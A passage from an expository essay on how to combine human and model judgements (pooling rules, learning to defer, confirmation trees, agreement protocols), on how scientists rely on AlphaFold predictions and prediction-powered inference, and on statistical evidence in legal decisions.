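It too needs only a weight, and it too leaves two judgements of 70% at 70%. It differs from averaging in giving more influence to probabilities near 0% or 100%. A third rule multiplies the two judgements as independent evidence:

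combined odds = model's odds × clinician's odds ÷ base-rate odds

Dividing avoids counting the base rate twice. The table compares the three rules at a base rate of 50%, with equal weights for the first two.

| Model | Clinician | Average | Geometric pool | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 99.99% | 20% | 60% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

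Geometric pooling fails when one party is overconfident. If the model gives 99.99% where 90% would be accurate, the clinician's doubts barely change the result. The last row could be a broken-leg case, in which she knows that a surgeon has already removed the organ. Her 0% is then correct, and the average of 40% is far too high. But if her 0% is a mistake, the other two rules still give 0% for any model probability below 100%.

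Multiplying needs calibrated probabilities from both parties, the base rate and unrelated errors. In the earlier example of shared errors, it would give 89% for a patient whom both flag, when the true figure is 63%. A hospital with enough past patients can allow for this by finding the constant *k* and the exponents *a* and *b* that best predict the outcomes:

combined odds = *k* × (model's odds)^*a* × (clinician's odds)^*b*

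This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In the example of the two 70% judgements, exponents of 1 give 84%, exponents of 0.5 give 70%, and exponents of 0.75 give 78%. The best values depend on how much the clinician's information overlaps with the model's, so they may change after a software update or once clinicians start looking at the model's output before they judge.

### Combining a verdict with a probability

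Clinicians usually give a verdict and not a probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, treat the verdict as data. They first recalibrate the model. Then they draw up a table of the person's past answers, called a confusion matrix, which records how often she gives each answer when each condition is the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

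probability of a condition ∝ how often she gives this answer when the condition is present × model's calibrated probability of the condition

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% probability of disease and the clinician flags the scan. She flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the two products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for disease and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for no disease. Dividing 0.24 by their sum, 0.31, gives a 77% probability of disease. If she clears the scan, the probability falls to 9%.

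Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of pictures of everyday things, such as cars and dogs, which online workers had labelled. They found that a network could improve people's answers even when it was less accurate than they were. On the first set, one network was wrong on 6.1% of pictures, people on 4.6% and the combination on 2.9%. On the second set, which used distorted pictures, another network was wrong on 11.1%, people on 10.0% and the combination on 6.6%.

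Ten pictures with known answers were enough to produce a combination that was more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. A table comparing people's answers with the correct ones for ten kinds of object has 100 cells, which ten pictures can't fill, so the method starts by assuming that people are usually right and adjusts that assumption as data come in. A hospital would need many more cases to discover that its clinicians often confuse two particular diseases.

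How well the method works also depends on how confident the model is. Kerrigan and colleagues changed a network's probabilities without changing any of its answers. The combination did little better than the network alone when they made the network very overconfident, and little better than the person alone when they made it very underconfident.

A confusion matrix treats a clinician's hesitant flag the same as a confident one, and the method assumes conditional independence. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems. The study collected 28,997 classifications of distorted pictures from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Its statistical model assumes that the person and the machine each give every possible label a hidden score, and it estimates how strongly their scores are correlated.

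The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. For two equally able parties with correlation *ρ*, combining them multiplies their ability to tell the right label from the wrong ones by

√(2 ÷ (1 + *ρ*))

This is a gain of about 8% at a correlation of 0.7 and about 20% at 0.4. A person may therefore gain more from a network than from an equally able second person. Steyvers and colleagues found that this could hold even when the network was less accurate than the person, as long as the two were fairly close. If one was much more accurate, the best pair was two people or two networks, whichever kind was better.

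Confidence ratings helped too. On the most distorted pictures, the full method was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the people's ratings and 70.1% without the networks' probabilities. Asking clinicians how sure they are takes little effort, so a small gain may be worth having.

Correlation is a more serious problem for the simpler method. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that Kerrigan's method counts evidence twice when the person and the model use the same information. Suppose the model has extracted everything a scan can reveal and correctly gives a 70% probability of disease. A clinician who has seen only the same scan has nothing to add, but if she flags it, the formula raises the probability to 95%. In this situation, improving the model makes the problem worse, because less of what the clinician sees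 is new.

Their experiments partly support this. They combined a network with people's labels for the distorted pictures, and the best-calibrated version of the network never produced the best combination. This is in tension with the earlier finding by Kerrigan and colleagues that calibration lowered the combination's error rate. For images of skin lesions, Nalisnick and colleagues used other classifiers to simulate people. The combination was best with the best-calibrated network when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated network when the simulated person used the same image as the network. Real dermatologists see both the image and the patient, so their results would probably fall in between.

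### Assigning each case to one party

A hospital can avoid counting evidence twice by using only one judgement per patient. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, because software learns when to pass a case to a person. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, the rule is:

send the case to the clinician if her chance of being right > the model's probability for its most likely answer

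If the model gives a patient a 30% probability of disease, its most likely answer is "no disease", with a probability of 70%. If clinicians are right about 89% of similar scans, a clinician should read this one. To estimate that 89%, the hospital needs past scans with the clinicians' readings and the true diagnoses. When misses do more harm than false alarms, the hospital should instead compare the expected harm of using the model's answer with that of using the clinician's.

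Even a crude rule can help. The model in the earlier example was right about 846 of the 900 patients on the main scanner but only 54 of the 100 on the portable one. If the clinician is 89% accurate on both scanners and reads only the portable scans, leaving the rest to the model, the hospital gets 935 of 1,000 patients right, compared with 900 for the model alone. She also reads 900 fewer scans than if she read them all.

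The rule fails when the clinician has information that the software lacks. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of scan. A third of these patients have an earlier scan in a paper file, and the clinician, who can consult it, judges 98% of those cases correctly. She judges 71% of the others correctly. Her average is 80%, so the software assigns all these patients to the model. If the software had a record of who had an earlier scan, it could send those patients to her, and overall accuracy would rise to 89%.

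Nalisnick and colleagues prove that no amount of training on the visible data can remove this kind of loss. It disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the model or the clinician is the better choice. Combining the two judgements has an advantage here because the clinician's verdict on the patient already reflects what she knows. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that, to choose perfectly between the model and an expert, the software would need to know so much about when the expert is right that it might hardly need her.

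Assignment still makes sense when people combine judgements badly, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did, or when there are too few people to look at every case. When online platforms moderate content, for example, software removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to people.

### What no fixed rule can guarantee

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no rule for combining judgements in yes/no decisions works everywhere without local data. They assume that every party gives calibrated probabilities and that a rule always turns the same probabilities into the same verdict. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the population. They show that a rule can meet even this low standard only if it always follows the same party, except when another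 party is completely certain.

An example with 100 patients shows how averaging can fail.

| Clinician | Model | Patients | Patients with the disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 0 | 20% |

The clinician and the model are both well calibrated. The clinician gives 50 patients a 60% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. The clinician gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them have it. The model's figures are the same, but its two groups contain somewhat different patients. If a probability above 50% counts as "disease", each is right about 70 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, all of whom have the disease. The average gives those patients a 40% chance, which counts as "no disease", so it is right about only 60 patients overall.

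Following whichever party is more confident does no better, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is, so the answer is still "no disease". Multiplying the two judgements as independent evidence gives 36% when they disagree, which leads to the same answer. But a hospital that had recorded both judgements and the outcomes would notice that every patient with conflicting judgements had the disease. A rule based on that record would classify 80 patients correctly.

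The theorem rules out a guarantee for any fixed rule that sometimes sides with one party and sometimes with another, including averaging, majority votes and following the most confident party. It doesn't show that these rules usually do badly, and a population in which disagreement always means disease must be rare. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs more than calibration. Either the parties' errors must be independent, as in the classic results about juries and crowds, or someone must have data on how the parties' judgements and the outcomes are related. A hospital can't assume that the errors are independent, so it has to collect the data.

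The exception for certainty suggests that the second party should correct only obvious mistakes. This resembles Lackey's policy of deferring to an authority unless you are sure it is wrong, but with a much stricter meaning of "sure". A calibrated party who gives 100% is never wrong. Even 95% isn't enough, because a party who is right in 95% of the cases where they give that figure may be right much less often when the other party disagrees. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so the theorem's exception covers few of them.

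### A second person to break ties

Voting doesn't work with two parties. If their votes have unequal weights, the one with more weight always wins, and if the weights are equal, every disagreement is a tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI system judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their verdict stands.
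3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's output, decides between the two verdicts.

The procedure works much like Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, and it needs no data on past cases. If everyone's errors are unrelated, each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, then

accuracy = *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With the clinician's 89% and the model's 90%, the result is about 97%. On the 1,000 patients, the tree would find about 93 of the 100 with the disease and wrongly flag about 25 healthy ones. The model alone would find 90 and wrongly flag 90. A second clinician would have to read 188 scans.

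Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. They reanalysed 10 existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions during colonoscopies, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they worked out what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people who had judged that case unaided.

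The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, ranging from 22% for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews.

The two methods differed mainly in how they settled disagreements:

| | People given advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI disagreed and was right: final answer followed the AI | 34% | 71% |
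| AI disagreed and was wrong: final answer rejected the AI's | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The second person in the tree had no first answer to defend, and so accepted far more of the AI's correct verdicts but also more of its mistakes. The tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

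The 47% figure also suggests that people and AI systems find the same cases hard. If the second person's errors were unrelated to the AI's, she would reject its mistakes about as often as she is right in general, but she rejected them slightly less than half the time.

Shared errors lower the tree's accuracy in two ways. First, nobody checks a case when the first clinician and the model agree. In the earlier example of shared errors, they agree on the wrong verdict for 51 of 1,000 patients, compared with 11 if their errors are unrelated. A second clinician who was never wrong could therefore raise accuracy to only 94.9%, and an ordinary one with unrelated errors would raise it to about 93.6%. Second, the two clinicians may make the same mistakes. If the second always sided with the first, accuracy would be 89%, the same as for one clinician working alone.

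The comparison with advice also favours the tree because the tree uses a second person in about a third of cases, while people given advice decide alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra person and not from withholding the advice. The gain also depends heavily on how good that person, the tiebreaker, is. In the five datasets that recorded the same people's judgements with and without advice, weak performers scored 17 points higher with a strong tiebreaker than with advice. With a weak tiebreaker, everyone did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore give first readings to junior doctors and disputed scans to senior ones.

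People given an explanation with the AI's advice were usually still less accurate than the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with people given 16 kinds of explained advice. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the comparisons, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. The 3 in which it was less accurate all came from the study of fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. With those figures the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%, so following the AI would be much better than using the tree.

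The tree always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of the three parties, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. Its advantage over an ordinary vote is that it takes less of people's time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The paper also shows that the tree can beat both the AI and the three-person vote only if people and the AI are similarly accurate and don't make too many of the same mistakes.

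### Exchanging estimates until they agree

The clinician and the model could also exchange estimates and revise them. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start with the same probabilities must end up with the same probability for an event if their final probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

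Later work turned the theorem into a procedure. In the earlier example of two independent 70% judgements, the model outputs 70%, and the clinician combines this with her own evidence and replies 84%. The model can then calculate from her reply how strong her evidence was, and update its own estimate to 84%. This pools the evidence without anyone having to describe it, which is useful when a clinician has noticed something that is hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

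Aumann's theorem assumes perfect reasoners. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace this with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. If the model has just said 70% and the clinician answers 80%, then about 80% of the patients in such exchanges should have the disease, and the same must hold for every other pair of answers and for the model's replies to her. They give an algorithm that makes any model meet its side of the condition. If both parties meet it over a long series of cases, then in all but a share *δ* of cases they come within *ε* of each other after at most

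1 ÷ (*ε*²*δ*)

statements, and the final estimates are more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

The limit is 1,000 statements for estimates to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases, however complicated the evidence is. Real exchanges may be far shorter. The condition on the clinician is harder to meet. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that such procedures assume both parties hold probabilities and communicate them. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did state probabilities, but their automation neglect and correlation neglect would probably have kept them from meeting the condition.

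A person and a model can also agree without having pooled what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, which can be put in medical terms. Suppose a drug harms all patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, and no one else. Each variant occurs in half of patients, independently of the other. The clinician knows only whether the patient has the first variant, and the model has data only on the second. Each therefore puts the chance of harm at 50%, and they agree at once. Combining their information on the two variants would have shown for certain whether the drug would harm the patient.

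The same paper shows, however, that under some conditions parties who reach agreement can predict as well as the best formula of a chosen type, such as a weighted sum, applied to their combined information. The main condition is that whenever the combined information would improve on a constant guess, at least one party's own information must also improve on it, if only slightly. The gene example breaks this condition.

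Stopping at the first agreement can also be a mistake. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) points out that parties can agree, disagree again and then agree on something else.

The form of the messages also matters. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares exchanging probabilities with exchanging recommended actions. In one of its mathematical examples, the first party starts at 70%. The second party's evidence lowers this to 55%. Hearing that figure lets the first party interpret another piece of its own evidence, which lowers the estimate to 45% and changes the best action. If they exchange only "yes" or "no", both say "yes" and the first party doesn't learn of the second party's doubt. In this example, the final action is wrong for the available evidence in a quarter of cases.

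Shi and colleagues then tested AI agents that each saw a different part of a maze. When language models stated probabilities in words, they often did no better than when they only proposed moves, because those probabilities were biased. The causes included overconfidence, underconfidence and possibly sycophancy. Correcting the probabilities with data from past exchanges improved the results for every language model tested. The experiments included no people, but a clinician's replies could have the same biases. A hospital could estimate a similar correction only if it recorded every statement in the exchange and the final diagnosis.

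## Predictions that scientists can check

A scientist can usually test a model's prediction, so she doesn't have to decide in advance whether to believe it. But because tests take time and money, she has to decide how far to rely on the model before testing, and which predictions to test first.

Suppose a laboratory is looking for antibiotics in a library of 10,000 compounds, of which 100 would work, and it can test only 100. If it picks them at random, it can expect to find one that works. If it tests a model's top 100 and 20 of them work, the model was wrong about 80% of its picks, but the laboratory has found 20 times as many useful compounds as it could expect from picking at random. That error rate would be terrible for a final diagnosis, but it is acceptable here because each wrong prediction wastes only one test.

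It is sometimes better to start with a compound lower on the list. If a compound from a new class of antibiotics would be worth ten times as much as another version of an existing drug, it is the better one to test even if its chance of success is 10% and the familiar one's is 40%. Testing only the top of the list also misses the 80 working compounds that the model ranked too low. Finding them takes many tests, since testing 100 of the other 9,900 compounds at random would find fewer than one on average.

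### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish how people arrive at a claim (the context of discovery) from their reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a model's opacity is a problem mainly in the context of justification. A scientist may follow an opaque model's suggestion if she then supports the resulting claim by other means.

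One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic one called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three geometric quantities mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, found knots that violated it, and revised it. They then proved the revised version, and others can check the proof without knowing anything about the network.

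In another example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory. Researchers then found that three physical quantities, which geophysicists hadn't considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Duede holds that the justification for the improved theory doesn't depend on the network. This example is less clear-cut than the knots, because there is no proof. Part of the evidence for the new theory is that it predicts aftershocks well, so scientists should test it on earthquakes that weren't used to choose the three quantities.

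The distinction is harder to apply when scientists can check only a tiny share of a model's predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its public database holds over 200 million predicted structures. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that solving one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and that scientists have solved the structures of fewer than 0.1% of known protein sequences. At $100,000 each, checking every structure in the database would cost about $20 trillion.

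Researchers use the unchecked predictions anyway. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) lists work that uses them to determine what proteins do and to find drug targets, and notes that developers have reportedly used them to train AlphaFold 3. A researcher who builds her next study on a predicted structure without testing it is treating it as an established result, even if she calls it a hypothesis. Duede classes protein folding as justification largely for this reason. The distinction is sound, but it makes relying on an opaque model acceptable only if someone eventually tests the claim. Otherwise, the researcher needs evidence of how often such predictions are right when people check them.

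### What AlphaFold's confidence scores mean

AlphaFold gives each residue (amino acid) in a protein chain a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the predicted structure is around that residue. A score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, compared predictions with recent experimental structures to find out what the scores mean in practice. They report errors in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.

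| pLDDT score | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row compares crystals of the same protein that packed differently, so it shows roughly how much structures vary without any prediction error. The scores are informative, since errors grow steadily as the score falls. But even in the top band, one residue in ten is badly misplaced.

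How much an error matters depends on what the scientist is doing. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but it could ruin an attempt to fit a drug into a pocket. Suppose ten residues line the pocket, all with confidence scores above 90. If their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one was more than 2 Å out of place would be 65%. The real chance is probably lower, because whole regions tend to shift together, but still too high for her to skip the experiment.

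The scores also describe only local accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues found that distances between nearby atoms were typically off by about 0.1 Å, but distances of around 50 Å were off by 0.7 Å. AlphaFold gives a separate score, the predicted aligned error, for how well it has placed distant parts of the protein relative to each other.

They also examined side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the main chain. Among residues with scores of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed from the experimental model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of experimental structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that mattered to the biologists, since 53 of the 733 that the original papers discussed by name (also 7%) were incompatible with the data.

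These proteins were easier to predict than most. In the study, 86% of their residues scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins, although many of the low scores among human proteins probably belong to regions with no fixed shape. The predictions also leave out drugs, ions and chemical modifications, so a scientist who knows that her protein binds a metal ion has relevant information that the model lacks.

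Terwilliger and colleagues advise scientists to treat the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses, to take the scores into account, and to confirm details by experiment, especially interactions that the prediction leaves out. In *AlphaFold*, a company retrospective, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) say that AlphaFold 2 "solved the protein structure prediction problem". Both positions are defensible because predicting how a chain folds is easier than placing every atom that a drug might touch.

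Structural biologists seem to be following that advice. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which biologists solve structures by experiment has barely changed since the predictions came out in 2021. The predictions now help with the experiments. X-ray crystallography records the intensity of scattered waves but not their phases, and researchers usually recover the phases by starting from a similar structure. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's work, reports that by the end of the study period, researchers were using AlphaFold templates for more than half of the structures with no solved relative. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how the main crystallography software now imports the predictions and converts their pLDDT scores for this purpose.

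Terwilliger and colleagues started from AlphaFold predictions when they made their maps, and the maps still showed mistakes in those predictions. This gives some reassurance that starting from a prediction does not bias the result towards it.

### Correcting an average with a few checks

Many studies need an average over thousands of predictions and not the truth about any one of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to correct such an average by checking a small sample. Suppose astronomers want to know what share of galaxies have spiral arms. A model labels 10,000 images and marks 30% as spirals. People then check 200 other images, of which the model marks 31% as spirals but only 26% really are. The model overstates the share by 5 percentage points, so the astronomers subtract 5 from its average:

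corrected average = 30% − (31% − 26%) = 25%

They could use the 26% from the checked images, but 200 is a small sample. The model marked a slightly larger share of the 200 as spirals than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many spirals, and the corrected average allows for this.

The 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ number checked + variance of its labels ÷ number unchecked)

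If the model was wrong about 18 of the 200 images, with 14 false spirals and 4 missed ones, the three ways of estimating the share compare like this:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 29% to 31% |
| Checked images alone | 26% | 20% to 32% |
| Both, with the correction | 25% | 21% to 29% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the model's errors and can easily miss the true value. Without the model, people would have to check about 420 images to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

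Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data. In one test, they asked whether chemical modifications to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed shape, a question researchers had studied using AlphaFold's predictions. Treating the predictions as true greatly exaggerated the association. With the correction, they needed 316 checked residues to establish it, compared with 799 without the model. The saving was smaller for a question about gene expression, where the figures were 764 and 900.

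A poor model can make the estimate worse. If it had been wrong about 70 of the 200 galaxies, with 40 false spirals and 30 missed ones, the averages would be the same but the interval would be about 8 points either side, compared with 6 for the checked images alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, *λ*:

estimate = 26% + *λ* × (30% − 31%)

A weight of 1 gives the original method's 25%, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The newer method chooses the weight, *λ*, from the data, so it relies less on a model that predicts badly.

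The basic method doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but it does require that the checked items be a random sample from the same population as the rest, that the model has not learned from any of them, and that the checks are correct. If the astronomers checked only bright, clear images, and the model overstated the share of spirals in those by just 1 percentage point, they would confidently arrive at the wrong answer, 29%. Angelopoulos and colleagues have extended the method to some cases in which the checked items come from a different population than the rest.

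*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. It also found that an earlier correction by Wang and colleagues guarantees this only under very strong assumptions.

Solved protein structures often violate the assumptions. They aren't a random sample, because laboratories choose proteins that are medically important or easy to work with, and AlphaFold was trained on many of these structures. In their AlphaFold example, Angelopoulos and colleagues could check a random sample of residues because they already had the answers for all 10,803. A laboratory that relies on existing structures can't choose its sample at random.

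When its assumptions hold, the method justifies using a network's outputs as evidence for a finding even if the network is not transparent. It also answers Duede's doubts about relying on a model's test record, because it measures the model's error on a random sample, and many disciplines accept estimates from random samples. The justification covers only the average, so an astronomer interested in one particular galaxy still has to look at it.

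### Whether shared models narrow the search

A popular model can also influence which questions scientists ask. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of scientific monocultures, in which some methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out others. They compare this to growing a single crop, which is efficient but more vulnerable to pests. Scientists might believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) notes that this can happen even when no one consciously defers to a model, because research tools can contain hidden choices about which sources to consult or how to rank results.

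Laboratories that use the same model also make the same mistakes. Suppose three laboratories are looking for antibiotics, and each one's method misses 30% of the compounds that work. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss less than 3% of those compounds, but if they all use the same model, they will all miss the same 30%.

The evidence that science is narrowing is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than similar-sized batches of other papers, and they were concentrated in areas with plentiful data. But this comparison between two groups of papers doesn't show that AI narrowed science as a whole. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and scientists may have chosen AI for problems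 that already had plenty of data.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to see whether the diversity of topics changed after language models became popular in late 2022. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline had begun years earlier. A sharper fall in biomedical papers came largely from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions. A few years may be too short for a monoculture to show up, and a measure based on vocabulary could miss a narrowing of methods. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel, though the result depends on how researchers use AI.

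AlphaFold provides a better test, because its predictions arrived suddenly and were much better for some proteins than for others. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that full coverage by usable predictions raised the number of experimental structures for a protein by 41%. The growth came from further work on proteins that scientists had already studied. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with new folds became less common.

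Other studies suggest the opposite. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 was released. These findings are partly compatible, because a biologist can use a predicted structure to study a neglected protein without solving its structure by experiment. Mohnen and Gans's 41% is also a relative increase, so it is consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that the overall rate of experiments hardly changed. But Hill and Stein also cite work by Qian, who found that structural biologists were moving away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, which is hard to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's result.

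Later models will learn from today's experiments, so if Mohnen and Gans are right, the shift could leave those models with fewer unusual proteins to learn from. Scientists would also have fewer chances to discover how badly the models predict such proteins. Funders could pay for structures that laboratories have little reason to solve on their own. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme, did this from 2000 to 2017 by choosing targets from large protein families with no known structure. Each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Fewer than 3% of the chosen targets ever produced one, so the programme mostly ended up with the proteins that were easiest to solve.

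## Predictions about an individual in court

Unlike a scientist, a court usually can't test a prediction before acting on it. It also has to ask whether a prediction is the right kind of evidence, because courts sometimes refuse to act on claims that are very probably true.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid to get in. The organisers sue one spectator, knowing nothing about him except that he was there. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, and the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. Yet few people think he should lose. Even if only 10 people had paid, making the probability 99%, the same reasoning would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 10 who paid.

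Suppose instead that half of the crowd paid, and that a steward who is right nine times out of ten testifies that she saw this man climb the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is now 90%, lower than before, but a court could well find against him. Philosophers call the ticket figures bare statistical evidence, because they describe a group the man belongs to without tying him in particular to the act.

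### What the ticket figures lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation is about causes. If the man climbed the fence, his climbing caused the steward's testimony but barely affected the ticket figures.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point out that if he had paid, the steward would probably not have testified against him. But the organisers would have counted 11 tickets instead of 10, and their case against him would have been just as strong. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives. If a court would hold every spectator liable whether or not he had paid, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from a lawsuit.

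Martin Smith's explanation is that evidence gives a claim normic support if the claim turning out to be false would need explaining. If the steward is wrong, there must be a reason, such as bad light or a grudge. If the man turns out to be one of the 10 who paid, nothing needs explaining, because some people did pay.

A more practical explanation is that the organisers could have brought better evidence, and their failure to do so counts against them. The reference-class problem also applies, since the man may belong to another group, such as regular visitors, most of whom paid. These explanations probably account for only part of people's reluctance, because it remains even when nobody could have found better evidence.

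In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) argue that some probabilities calculated by software are more than bare statistics and can meet the standard of proof. Their main example is a "cold hit", in which police identify a suspect only by searching a DNA database for a match to a sample from the crime scene. They argue that such a match can give normic support to the claim that the suspect left the sample, meaning that the match would need a special explanation if the claim were false.

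This seems right when a chance match would be extraordinary. Suppose 3 million people could have left the sample. If one innocent person in a billion would match it, a chance match among them is very unlikely and would call for an explanation. If one in a million would match, we should expect about three innocent matches as well as the guilty one, so a chance match needs no more explanation than a paid ticket does. With no other evidence, the probability that the suspect left the sample is then only about 25%.

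### Guilt and future conduct

A risk score is closer to the ticket figures than to the DNA match, because it estimates how often people with a similar record and background were arrested again or missed a court date. Schmidt and colleagues raise problems for such scores. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) links the wider unease about algorithms in legal decisions to the same debate.

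Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, extends the worry beyond courts. In one example, a bank wants to lend to applicants who will repay, and its algorithm uses information such as employment status to predict who will default. Holm argues against relying exclusively on such predictions when they are purely statistical. An obvious reply is that if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer, refusing to use it means turning away more people who would have repaid. The loan officer may not have a better kind of evidence either, since he also infers what an applicant will do from what similar people have done.

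Holm's argument is much stronger for guilt than for predictions. A past crime can leave traces, such as a witness's memory, so a court can reasonably insist on such traces as evidence. But a crime that someone might commit next month hasn't caused anything yet, so courts couldn't make any predictions if they required evidence of this kind.

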